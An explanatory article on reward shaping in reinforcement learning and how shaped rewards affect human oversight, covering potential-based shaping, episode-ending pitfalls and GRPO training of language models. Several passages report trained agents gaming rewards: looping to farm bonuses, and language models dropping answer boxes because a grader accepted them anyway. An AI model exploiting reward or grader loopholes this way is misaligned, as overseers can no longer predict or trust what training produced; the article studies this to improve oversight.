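# Reward shaping and reward legibility: whether rewards that are easy to learn from must be hard to oversee

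## What reward shaping is and what it means for a reward to be legible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores what happened with a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone showing the system the correct action. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of large language models. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards, for signs of progress, to a task whose own reward comes rarely or late.

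Shaping makes a trained system harder to oversee. People read the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, to find out what the training will favour, because it is the closest thing the system has to a written statement of its purpose. Extra rewards can make learning much faster, but they mix hints about how to reach the goal with rewards for the goal itself, and a hint of the wrong size can change the goal. People disagree about how deep this conflict goes.

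### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learning system, or agent, is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment moves it to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the reward function gives a number for that transition. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay:

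G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A γ near 1 makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With γ below 1, the return stays finite even when an episode never ends, which matters in the example below.

An agent moves along a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4. It can step left or right, and a step left from state 0 leaves it where it is. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to walk right, which has a discounted return of 1 from state 3, 0.9 from state 2, 0.81 from state 1 and 0.729 from state 0. The reward function doesn't mention speed, but discounting reduces the return by a tenth for every extra step. This is the task reward because it specifies what the designer wants achieved, before any guidance is added.

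### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor's task reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define a reward's density as the share of possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base amount, normally zero. They call a reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. They set no cut-off, so the definition ranks rewards by density but doesn't divide them into sparse and dense. The corridor has eight possible moves, two from each of four states, and only one is rewarded, so the reward's density is 1/8. A dense reward gives a signal on most steps, or for partial success.

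Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because the agent must first succeed by chance. An agent that starts in state 0 of a corridor and chooses left or right by coin flip needs 20 steps on average to reach state 4, while the direct route takes 4. With the goal at state 100, the average is 10,100. Other tasks are harder than a corridor. *Specification Gaming*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must get through many intermediate steps to reach a key, which random play is very unlikely to do. Devidze (2024) points out in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that even after a success, it is difficult to tell which actions in a long sequence earned it.

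Density is only a rough guide to learnability, meaning how quickly a given learner reaches good behaviour. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, three of which gave a reward, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, since fewer unrewarded transitions remained, yet an agent exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often. In another experiment, agents had to get past laser beams to reach an exit, and each agent earned an added reward the first time it crossed each beam. The reward came immediately in one version and up to four steps late in others. The density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came.

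### A bonus that changes the task

Shaping is the obvious response to a sparse reward. The word comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards behaviour that gets progressively closer to what is wanted. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, notes that most problems have a natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, and describes shaping as adding rewards for progress toward a good solution. The added reward is called the shaping reward. Some designers replace the original reward entirely, which is the general case Devidze studies.

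Suppose the corridor's designer adds a bonus b for every step right and nothing for a step left. This looks harmless, because right is the way to the goal. From state 2, walking to the goal now earns b for the first step and 1 + b, discounted once, for the second:

b + 0.9(1 + b) = 0.9 + 1.9b

The agent could also step right to state 3, back to state 2, right again, and carry on like that for ever. It would collect b on every other step and never end the episode:

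b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / 0.19

| Bonus b | Return from state 2, walking to the goal | Return from state 2, stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.27 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

When b is below about 0.27, the optimal policy goes to the goal from every state. Above that, the agent walks right as far as state 3 and turns around. The two policies differ only in state 3, one step short of the goal, so an observer who watched the first three moves from state 0 would see nothing wrong.

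The agent can loop because stepping left carries no penalty, so it can undo its progress and collect the bonus again for redoing it. Agents in real experiments have fallen into the same kind of loop, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that prevents it. The threshold also depends on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, it drops to about 0.02, so a bonus of 0.1, which was safe in the original corridor, would produce the loop.

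### What "legible" can mean

The agent reaches the goal under only one of the two rewards "1 at the goal plus 0.1 per step right" and "1 at the goal plus 0.5 per step right", but a reviewer who saw them would probably take them for one rule at two settings. Legibility, loosely, is how well a person can tell which behaviour a reward favours by inspecting it. The word covers at least three properties, brevity, separability and predictability, and a reward can have some of them without the others.

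Brevity means that the reward is short to state. Both corridor rewards have it, bonus included, since a single line describes either of them.

Separability means that a reader can tell the task from the guidance. The corridor reward is separable as long as the designer writes it as two terms. If it is instead printed as a list of rewards for stepping right from each state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5), the reader can't tell whether the designer values being in state 2 or only meant that reward as guidance. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) shows the effect on a ten-by-ten grid whose reward was 1 on a single corner square and 0 elsewhere. This reward was easy to read on a heat map, but became much harder to understand after the paper added shaping based on the distance to the goal, which didn't change the optimal policy. The two grid rewards look very different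 but favour the same behaviour, unlike the corridor rewards, which look alike but favour different behaviour. Guidance can also get into a reward unintentionally. Jenner and Gleave note that when a system learns its reward from human feedback, the feedback may already contain shaping, because people tend to reward incremental progress.

An overseer most needs predictability, the ability to say what an agent will do under the reward, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, review earlier studies that had people predict an agent's actions or pick out its optimal path, and conclude that there was no comprehensive way to assess such understanding. A later user study, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), showed participants a grid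 coloured by reward value and asked them separately to rank the squares by importance and to select the path that would earn the most. The corridor shows why these questions need separating. At b = 0.5, the final move is worth 1.5 and every other step right is worth 0.5. A reader who correctly ranks the final move first may well then wrongly predict that the agent will make it.

A reward can be legible if a reader can predict the outcome an agent will reach, even without predicting each move. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar neighbourhood cannot predict which turns a friend will take to the airport but can predict that they will arrive there. The paper uses the example to argue for inspecting rewards, because an objective may be simpler than the policy an agent learns in pursuing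 it, and this gap should widen as agents become more capable. Similarly, a reader who knows that a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win can predict almost nothing about its next move but a good deal about how its games will end. The corridor with a large bonus fails even this weaker test, because the reader is wrong about where the agent will end up.

Formal work often measures sparseness instead of measuring any of these properties directly. Devidze explicitly treats sparseness "as a proxy for ease of interpretability" and measures it by the number of states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. This is practical because an optimisation program can work with a count. The corridor's task reward scores 1 and the shaped reward scores 4 whether b is 0.1 or 0.5, so the count doesn't reflect the difference in b that decides whether the agent arrives. It also rates some rewards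 as hard to interpret even though people find them easy to understand. Jenner and Gleave point out that a dense reward can be simple to understand if, for example, it has one value in one region of the world and another value everywhere else. They treat sparseness as one of several sufficient conditions for readability, and suggest computing several equivalent versions of a reward, each simple in a different way, and letting the user choose.

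### Rewards for language models

Much the same terms apply when developers train language models with rewards. The model's answer to a prompt is the episode, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a grader, which may be a program, a test suite or another model, computes the reward. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to one prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained its reasoning models this way. The model writes 16 answers to a question, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73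 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when all the answers in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. A question far beyond the model therefore gives it nothing to learn from, which is the same exploration problem as in the corridor. Every token in an answer also receives the same credit, so when only the last step of a solution is wrong, the correct steps lose credit too.

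This kind of score, which covers only the final result, is called an outcome reward. A process reward also scores the steps. In one version that Singh and colleagues tested, the trainer cuts an answer at five points and has the model complete it several times from each point. The share of completions that end correctly estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment is credited with the change in that chance from its start to its end.

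DeepSeek's reward for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, was brief. It had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer by comparing it with a known result or running code against test cases, and the other checked that the reasoning sat between set tags. The reward's separability is less clear, because DeepSeek wanted the tags partly to make the reasoning easier to inspect, and the sum doesn't show whether they are an aim or an aid. Predictability can fail even with a grader this simple. One of Singh and colleagues' graders looked for the final answer in a box and, if it found no box, accepted the last number in the text. During training, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. The grader gave the same reward for a correct answer with or without a box, so someone reading its rules would have had no reason to expect the change.

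## The view that guidance can be added without changing the task

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a learning agent to drive a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. This was the same kind of loop that the agent in the corridor found when the bonus was large. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell traced failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that cannot cause them.

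Their result supports an optimistic view of the conflict between learnability and legibility. Guidance of the right form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a designer can add as much of it as the learner needs. An overseer who wants to know which behaviour the training favours can read only the task reward.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

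F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually adds reward, and moving back subtracts it, so the agent can't gain by making the same progress twice. The sufficiency half of the theorem is that a task with reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the task with reward R alone. This holds for any bounded potential, even a badly chosen one, and for any transition probabilities.

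The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

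If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the factor γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this total is the same for every policy. Adding the same constant to every policy's return can't change which policy has the highest return.

The argument applies to bad policies as well as good ones, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return under R also falls 0.05 short under R + F. In each state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

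Shaping rewards have a close parallel in physics, where the work needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on the heights of the start and end points and not on the path between them. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, made the parallel exact by building a version of calculus with a discount factor, in which the shaping reward is the gradient of the potential. They also proved a converse, that if every endless run from a given state collects the same total of some added reward, that reward must be the shaping reward of some potential.

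People sometimes explain the theorem by saying that the shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero. Parr (2024) gives this as the intuition for the undiscounted case, where it is exactly true, in *Shaping*, a university lecture. With discounting, individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the potentials are negative, the total for a whole lap can also be positive. But a lap also delays all later rewards, so they are discounted more. With this effect included, a lap changes the shaped return by exactly as much as it changes the return from the task reward alone.

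### What the necessity half claims

The theorem's other half is easier to misread. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it in full: if no potential Φ produces the shaping reward F, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. The theorem guarantees only that such a case exists, so F may do no harm in the task at hand.

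For example, the corridor's bonus b for each step right is not potential-based, yet a bonus of 0.1 left the optimal policy unchanged. If a potential Φ produced the bonus, Φ(0) would have to be 0, because a step left from state 0 leaves the agent in state 0 and earns no bonus. Φ(1) would also have to be 0, because a step left from state 1 to state 0 earns no bonus. A step right from 0 to 1 would then earn no bonus either, but it earns b. Whether the bonus changes the optimal policy depends on the size of the goal's reward. If that reward is cut from 1 to 0.3, finishing from state 3 earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while turning back and looping forever earns about 0.47, so the same bonus of 0.1 keeps the agent from the goal.

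The necessity half therefore limits what a designer who knows nothing about the environment can guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that other forms may fail "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Jenner and colleagues investigated how much a designer would have to know by considering one who knows which moves are impossible but not how likely the others are. Even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that is always safe, as long as the agent might be able to reach the different possible next states by choosing different actions.

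This form appeals to an overseer because it is easy to check. A reviewer can read the code and confirm that the added term is the discounted difference of one fixed function of the state, without understanding the function or knowing whether it is any good. By contrast, someone had to solve the corridor task to find out whether the bonus b was safe.

### The corridor with a perfect potential

The theorem allows any potential, but some help far more than others. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* suggests approximating the optimal value of each state, the return that the best policy earns from there. In the corridor these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3, and 0 at the goal, where nothing remains to be earned. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

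| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 | −0.154 |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 ≈ −0.073 | −0.073 |

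Every move to the right scores 0 and every move to the left brings an immediate penalty, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will walk to the goal without first having to reach it by chance.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that, in any task, if the potential is the optimal value, the expected shaped reward of an action is its value minus the value of the best action. This reward is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, so a mistake shows up on the step where the agent makes it.

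But a designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* tested guesses on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per step, and moves that went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An attempted step should gain roughly 0.8 squares, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The paper also tried half that potential. In a harder grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential used the number of flags already collected to estimate how much of the journey was left. The paper reports that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

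Later work has tried to automate the guess. Zou and colleagues learned a potential from a family of related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts, and applied it to new tasks in that family. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) showed a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot task, asked which image was closer to a goal described in words, and trained a potential on the answers. They could use a small, error-prone model because a wrong answer in a potential should only make learning slower. An earlier method used such answers as the reward itself, so a wrong answer could change what the agent was learning to do.

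In the total column, the move into the goal looks the same as any other step right, so the view depends on the designer keeping the task reward and the shaping term apart. Recovering the task reward from the totals alone is a separate problem, and a designer who wants the combined reward to be readable has to accept shaping that is sparser than a full potential.

### Shaping as a starting guess

For some learners, shaping with a potential is equivalent to giving them a better starting guess. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, each of which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning shifts the Q-value for that move part of the way towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value at s′.

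Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a research note first published in 2003, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward, and the other receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. When the shaped learner steps from state 3 back to state 2 in the corridor, with the perfect potential, it receives −0.19. Its table starts with zeros, so its error is −0.19 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.19. The unshaped learner receives 0 for the same step. Its table starts with 0.9 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, so its error is also 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

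Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make equal corrections as long as they have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values, so the two learners behave identically under them. These rules include always taking the action with the highest estimated value, doing so with occasional random moves (ε-greedy), and softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability.

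This equivalence explains why a potential can't change the task. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, and experience overwrites it. The equivalence also gives the view its clearest example, since the designer of a table-based learner can leave the reward unchanged and put the guidance into the table's initial values, as Wiewiora recommends. The result is weaker for other learners. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates. A network has no table to fill in, so a shaping reward may be the more practical way to supply the guess.

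### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by learning it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible if each potential is evaluated at the time the agent occupies the state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The potential used on arriving in a state is then the same one used on leaving it, so the terms cancel as before and the total is −Φ₀(s₀) plus a term for the end of the run. The cancellation depends on this exact timing. Bahrpeyma shows that it fails if a designer fades the guidance out by multiplying the shaping reward by a shrinking weight. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back, while the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. The agent receives 1 on the first step and −0.5 on the second, for a net gain of 0.5. To preserve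 the cancellation, the designer has to multiply each potential by the weight in force when the agent is in that state.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, with a flaw that took five years to come to light. It was meant to take any advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down", and automatically convert it into potential-based form. The method learns a potential over state-action pairs, with successive differences that approximate the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero.

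Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that moment, rather than to the potential's starting value of zero. Because this potential depends on the action, it shifts the values of some actions more than others. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the first action of a run stays optimal, but later ones may not. The original experiments didn't reveal the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer learned faster from good advice.

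They then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and reduces the bias to zero over time. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice. Advice may still do harm while it is active, so PIES relies on enough training remaining afterwards for the agent to unlearn any bad habits.

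Other researchers have tried to keep guidance that no simple potential can express. One example is intrinsic motivation, a bonus for exploring, typically for reaching unfamiliar states, that depends on the agent's whole history. Such a bonus can lead an agent to neglect its task, for example by staying in front of a source of random novelty. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* converts these bonuses to a safe form. In the simplest version, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and they are all subtracted on the last step of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. A generalisation spreads the subtractions over the episode, provided that each bonus is subtracted exactly once and never before the agent receives it.

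Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long and rewards very rare. None did better than an agent trained with the uncorrected bonus. Their method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. Suppose action A is worth 1.0 in task reward and action B 0.9, and B also earns a bonus of 0.3 while A earns none. The bonus would put B ahead, 1.2 to 1.0. ADOPS cuts it to just under 0.1, so that A stays ahead. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS did better than the uncorrected bonus.

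This doesn't contradict the necessity half of the theorem, because ADOPS uses knowledge of the task, namely how much each action is worth. The ideal version needs the true values, and the practical version uses the agent's own estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes that training settles on stable policies. With ADOPS, an overseer can no longer look at the form of the reward and confirm that it is safe, because its safety depends on estimates inside the agent.

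### Where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes if a run never ends. Most tasks do end, and then the potential of the final state stays in the return. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next move. If the episode ends before that move, the potential is never subtracted.

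Suppose an agent stands in a state with potential 3. A pit that ends the episode with no reward is one step away, and a goal with a reward of 1 is three steps away. The designer has based the potential on how far through the level a state lies, and has given both the pit and the goal a potential of 5. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

- pit, task reward only: 0
- goal, task reward only: 0.81 × 1 = 0.81
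- pit, with shaping: 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5
- goal, with shaping: 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5 − 3 = 1.455

The optimal policy is now to jump into the pit, although the shaping reward has the approved form on every move. The pit is worth more because the agent collects the potential of 5 two steps earlier there than at the goal. If the designer sets both final potentials to 0, the pit is worth −3 and the goal −2.19, which restores the original gap of 0.81.

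The usual rule, which Grześ established in 2017, is that every state that ends an episode must have potential 0. Müller and Kudenko add that this includes the state where a trainer cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps. Even adding the same constant to every reward breaks the rule, because it is equivalent to using the same nonzero potential in every state, including final ones. If 0.2 is added to every reward in the corridor, finishing from state 3 earns 1.2, but wandering forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Bahrpeyma points out that when a system learns its potential, the designer has to set the potential of final states to 0 explicitly, because the learning process doesn't guarantee it. Müller and Kudenko do this in their vision-language method, and cap all other potentials at 0.9, below the goal's reward of 1, so that the final step still earns something after the previous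 state's potential is subtracted.

A reviewer therefore has to check not only the formula but also the rules for ending episodes, which are often in a different part of the code from the reward.

### What a finite training run learns

The theorem is about optimal policies, but training stops after a limited number of steps, and the policy reached by then may be far from optimal. Two rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore produce agents that behave very differently.

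If state 0 of the corridor has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaping reward is −10 for leaving state 0 and −1 for stepping into the wall and staying there. Suppose an agent starts in state 0 with all its estimates at zero, replaces its old estimate completely after each move, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first time it steps right from state 0, its estimate for that action falls to −10. Its estimate for stepping left falls to −1, then −1.9, then −2.71, and approaches −10 without passing it, so the agent ends up walking into the wall forever. The true values are about −9.27 for right and −9.34 for left, so the optimal policy is still to go right, as the theorem guarantees. Random exploration would eventually get the agent out of this loop, but a training run might end first.

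A bad potential can delay learning enormously, even though it does not change the optimum. Parr describes the damage as limited, since the optimum is safe and the harm is slower learning and wasted exploration. But Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a distant goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the time to find the goal exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates keep it polynomial when actions have deterministic outcomes. Because a potential is equivalent to a set of starting estimates, the choice of potential can move a learner from one case to the other.

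Shaping can fail even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agent's starting value estimates. When these were all 0, the agent learned quickly but took a while to become steady. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Under this potential a correct move scores 0. If the estimates start at 1, every action scores worse than estimated, so the agent keeps trying all of them. If they start at −1, the first mediocre action it tries scores better than estimated, so the agent repeats it. Starting a hundredth away from zero, so that the agent slightly underestimated the best actions, removed the unsteadiness. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding for ε-greedy agents, that the speed of learning depends on how optimistic the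 starting estimates are compared with the potential.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and can make up for a poor starting table, though it may also make every ending look very good or very bad early in training. They also point out that a potential that varies smoothly can penalize progress. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.9 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004. The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can mislead a learner early on and would mislead a person who read the reward one step at a time.

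Results on larger problems are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with the potential-based kind on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. This may be the more useful property for oversight, because scale made the corridor's bonus hard to judge. Bahrpeyma concludes that the theory mostly establishes when shaping is safe and is much less useful for determining when it helps. There are partial results, such as a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience one kind of exploring learner needs.

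### Comparing whole answers to one prompt

When a language model is trained with GRPO, which scores several answers to one prompt and compares them, potential-based shaping can cancel out. Suppose a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, γ is 1, and a finished answer has potential 0. The shaping rewards over a whole answer then telescope to −Φ(prompt), whatever the answer contains. Every answer in the group has the same prompt, so each score shifts by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the shift.

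In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, a prompt potential of 0.25 lowers the score of each right answer to 0.75 and of each wrong one to −0.25. The average drops to 0 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. The guidance is safe because it has no effect on training. If all 16 answers fail, they all score −0.25 and the model still learns nothing from the group.

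Potential-based shaping can help only if the trainer gives credit step by step. The process reward described earlier is an example, with the chance of success as its potential. It credits each segment of an answer with the change in that chance, so the credits add up to the final result minus the chance at the start. Bahrpeyma lists a related method by Chan and colleagues (2024), who spread an answer's final score over its tokens and proved that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

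Step-by-step credit can also change the task. The theorem holds because later shaping penalties offset earlier shaping gains. If a trainer credits each segment only with its own reward, those penalties don't count against the segment that earned the gains. This does no harm when the potential is exactly right, as in the corridor with optimal values, but with a wrong potential the training favours whatever makes an unfinished answer look promising.

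Many language models also have no separate task reward for the theorem to protect. Bahrpeyma observes that potential-based shaping presupposes a task reward that is known and correct. When developers train on human preferences, a learned reward model replaces the task reward, so the shaping has no original to preserve. Where a task reward does exist, the guarantee preserves its mistakes too. A grader that accepts the last number in an unboxed answer will still do so, however carefully someone designs the shaping.

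### Replay buffers and reward normalisation

The theorem leaves out parts of modern training systems, such as the replay buffer, which stores past moves with their rewards so that the learner can train on them again. If the potential changes during training, the stored shaping rewards go out of date. Bahrpeyma separates three things a designer might want: potentials that pair up correctly, so that the sum still telescopes; a faithful record of the rewards the agent received; and a stable target for the learner. No way of storing the data provides all three without some drawback.

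Keeping the original potentials preserves the pairing and the record, but a training batch then mixes moves from many versions of the potential, and the target keeps shifting. Recomputing both potentials of every stored move with the latest version is valid at that moment, because the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but the learner faces a new shaped problem after every update. Updating only the potential on arrival and keeping the old one on departure is a mistake. If a state's potential has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, a stored move that stayed in that state would earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 at γ = 1 every time the learner revisited the move.

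Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards in their buffer after each update, and cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for the guarantee. Bahrpeyma does not accept this argument as it stands, because refreshing one potential would violate the theorem's conditions, and refreshing both would produce a series of fixed-potential problems, which the theorem doesn't cover. As a compromise, he suggests freezing the potential for a stretch of training and emptying or reweighting the buffer whenever the potential changes, though this would use less of the stored experience. He found no controlled study comparing the options.

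His survey also suggests that methods that revise an added reward during training don't usually guarantee that the optimal policies stay exactly the same. He credits six of the 21 he classified with this guarantee. None of the six selects its shaping by measuring performance on the task, which is how a designer would normally notice that the guidance was doing harm. He presents this as a pattern in the papers he reviewed, and sees no theoretical reason why a method couldn't both keep the guarantee and select its shaping this way.

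Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training to keep their size manageable, raises a smaller problem. Dividing the whole shaped reward by one fixed number is harmless, because it scales the task reward and the guidance equally. Subtracting a running average from every reward shifts them all by a constant, which has the effect on endings described above. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward as training proceeds can also change the effective weight of the task reward relative to the shaping. He advises designers to monitor the two separately and consider normalising them separately.

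## The view that informative rewards are harder to read

Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policies, but a useful potential usually gives most states a different number, and anyone who reads the combined reward has to make sense of them all. A less optimistic view holds that designers can't make a reward easier to learn from without making it harder to read, because a reward speeds up learning by carrying information about what to do, and added information gives people more to read.

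### Why sparse rewards are slow

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between left and right. Each attempt is one episode, which ends at the first wrong choice. The task reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. Until its first success, correct and incorrect choices both score zero, so an agent that learns only from rewards learns nothing from its failures.

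If the designer adds a reward for each correct choice, the agent needs to get each position wrong at most once, because a choice that earns nothing must be wrong. It opens the lock after 11 attempts on average and 21 at most. A 21st choice would double the expected number of attempts under the task reward, but would add only half an attempt on average with a reward for each correct choice.

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, studied a similar problem in a simple neural network model whose average behaviour they could calculate. The network makes T two-way decisions per episode, each in response to a new random input, and earns a reward only if every decision matches that of a reference network. It therefore has to learn a general rule rather than a fixed combination like the lock's. The expected reward stays near zero for a while, longer for larger T, and then rises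 quickly.

The equations show why. If the network gets a single decision right with probability P, the speed at which it comes to agree with the reference network contains the factor Pᵀ⁻¹. When T is 12, this factor is about 1/2,000 if the network is guessing (P = 0.5) and about 0.31 once P reaches 0.9, roughly 640 times larger.

Patel and colleagues also tried an easier condition, which gave the reward if at least n of 13 decisions were correct. Lowering n made the network learn faster at first but left it less accurate in the end. They found the same pattern in a video game where the agent had to dodge projectiles. Agents trained with four lives learned sooner than agents trained with one, but eventually did worse when both had only one life. "At least 10 correct" is as easy to read as "all 13 correct", so the easier condition sped up early learning and lowered final accuracy without making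 the reward less legible.

### Three properties that are hard to combine

Devidze treats reward design as a conflict between three properties. Invariance means that any policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal for the task. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the reward and diagnose its faults, and informativeness is how much it speeds up learning. The thesis rates six kinds of reward:

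| Kind of reward | Invariant | Interpretable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (success or nothing) | yes | yes | no |
| Hand-made, such as rewards for subgoals | no | yes | yes |
| Potential-based | yes | no | yes |
| Optimisation-based | yes | yes | no |
| Self-supervised | no | not applicable | yes |
| Structured, such as logical rules | no | yes | no |

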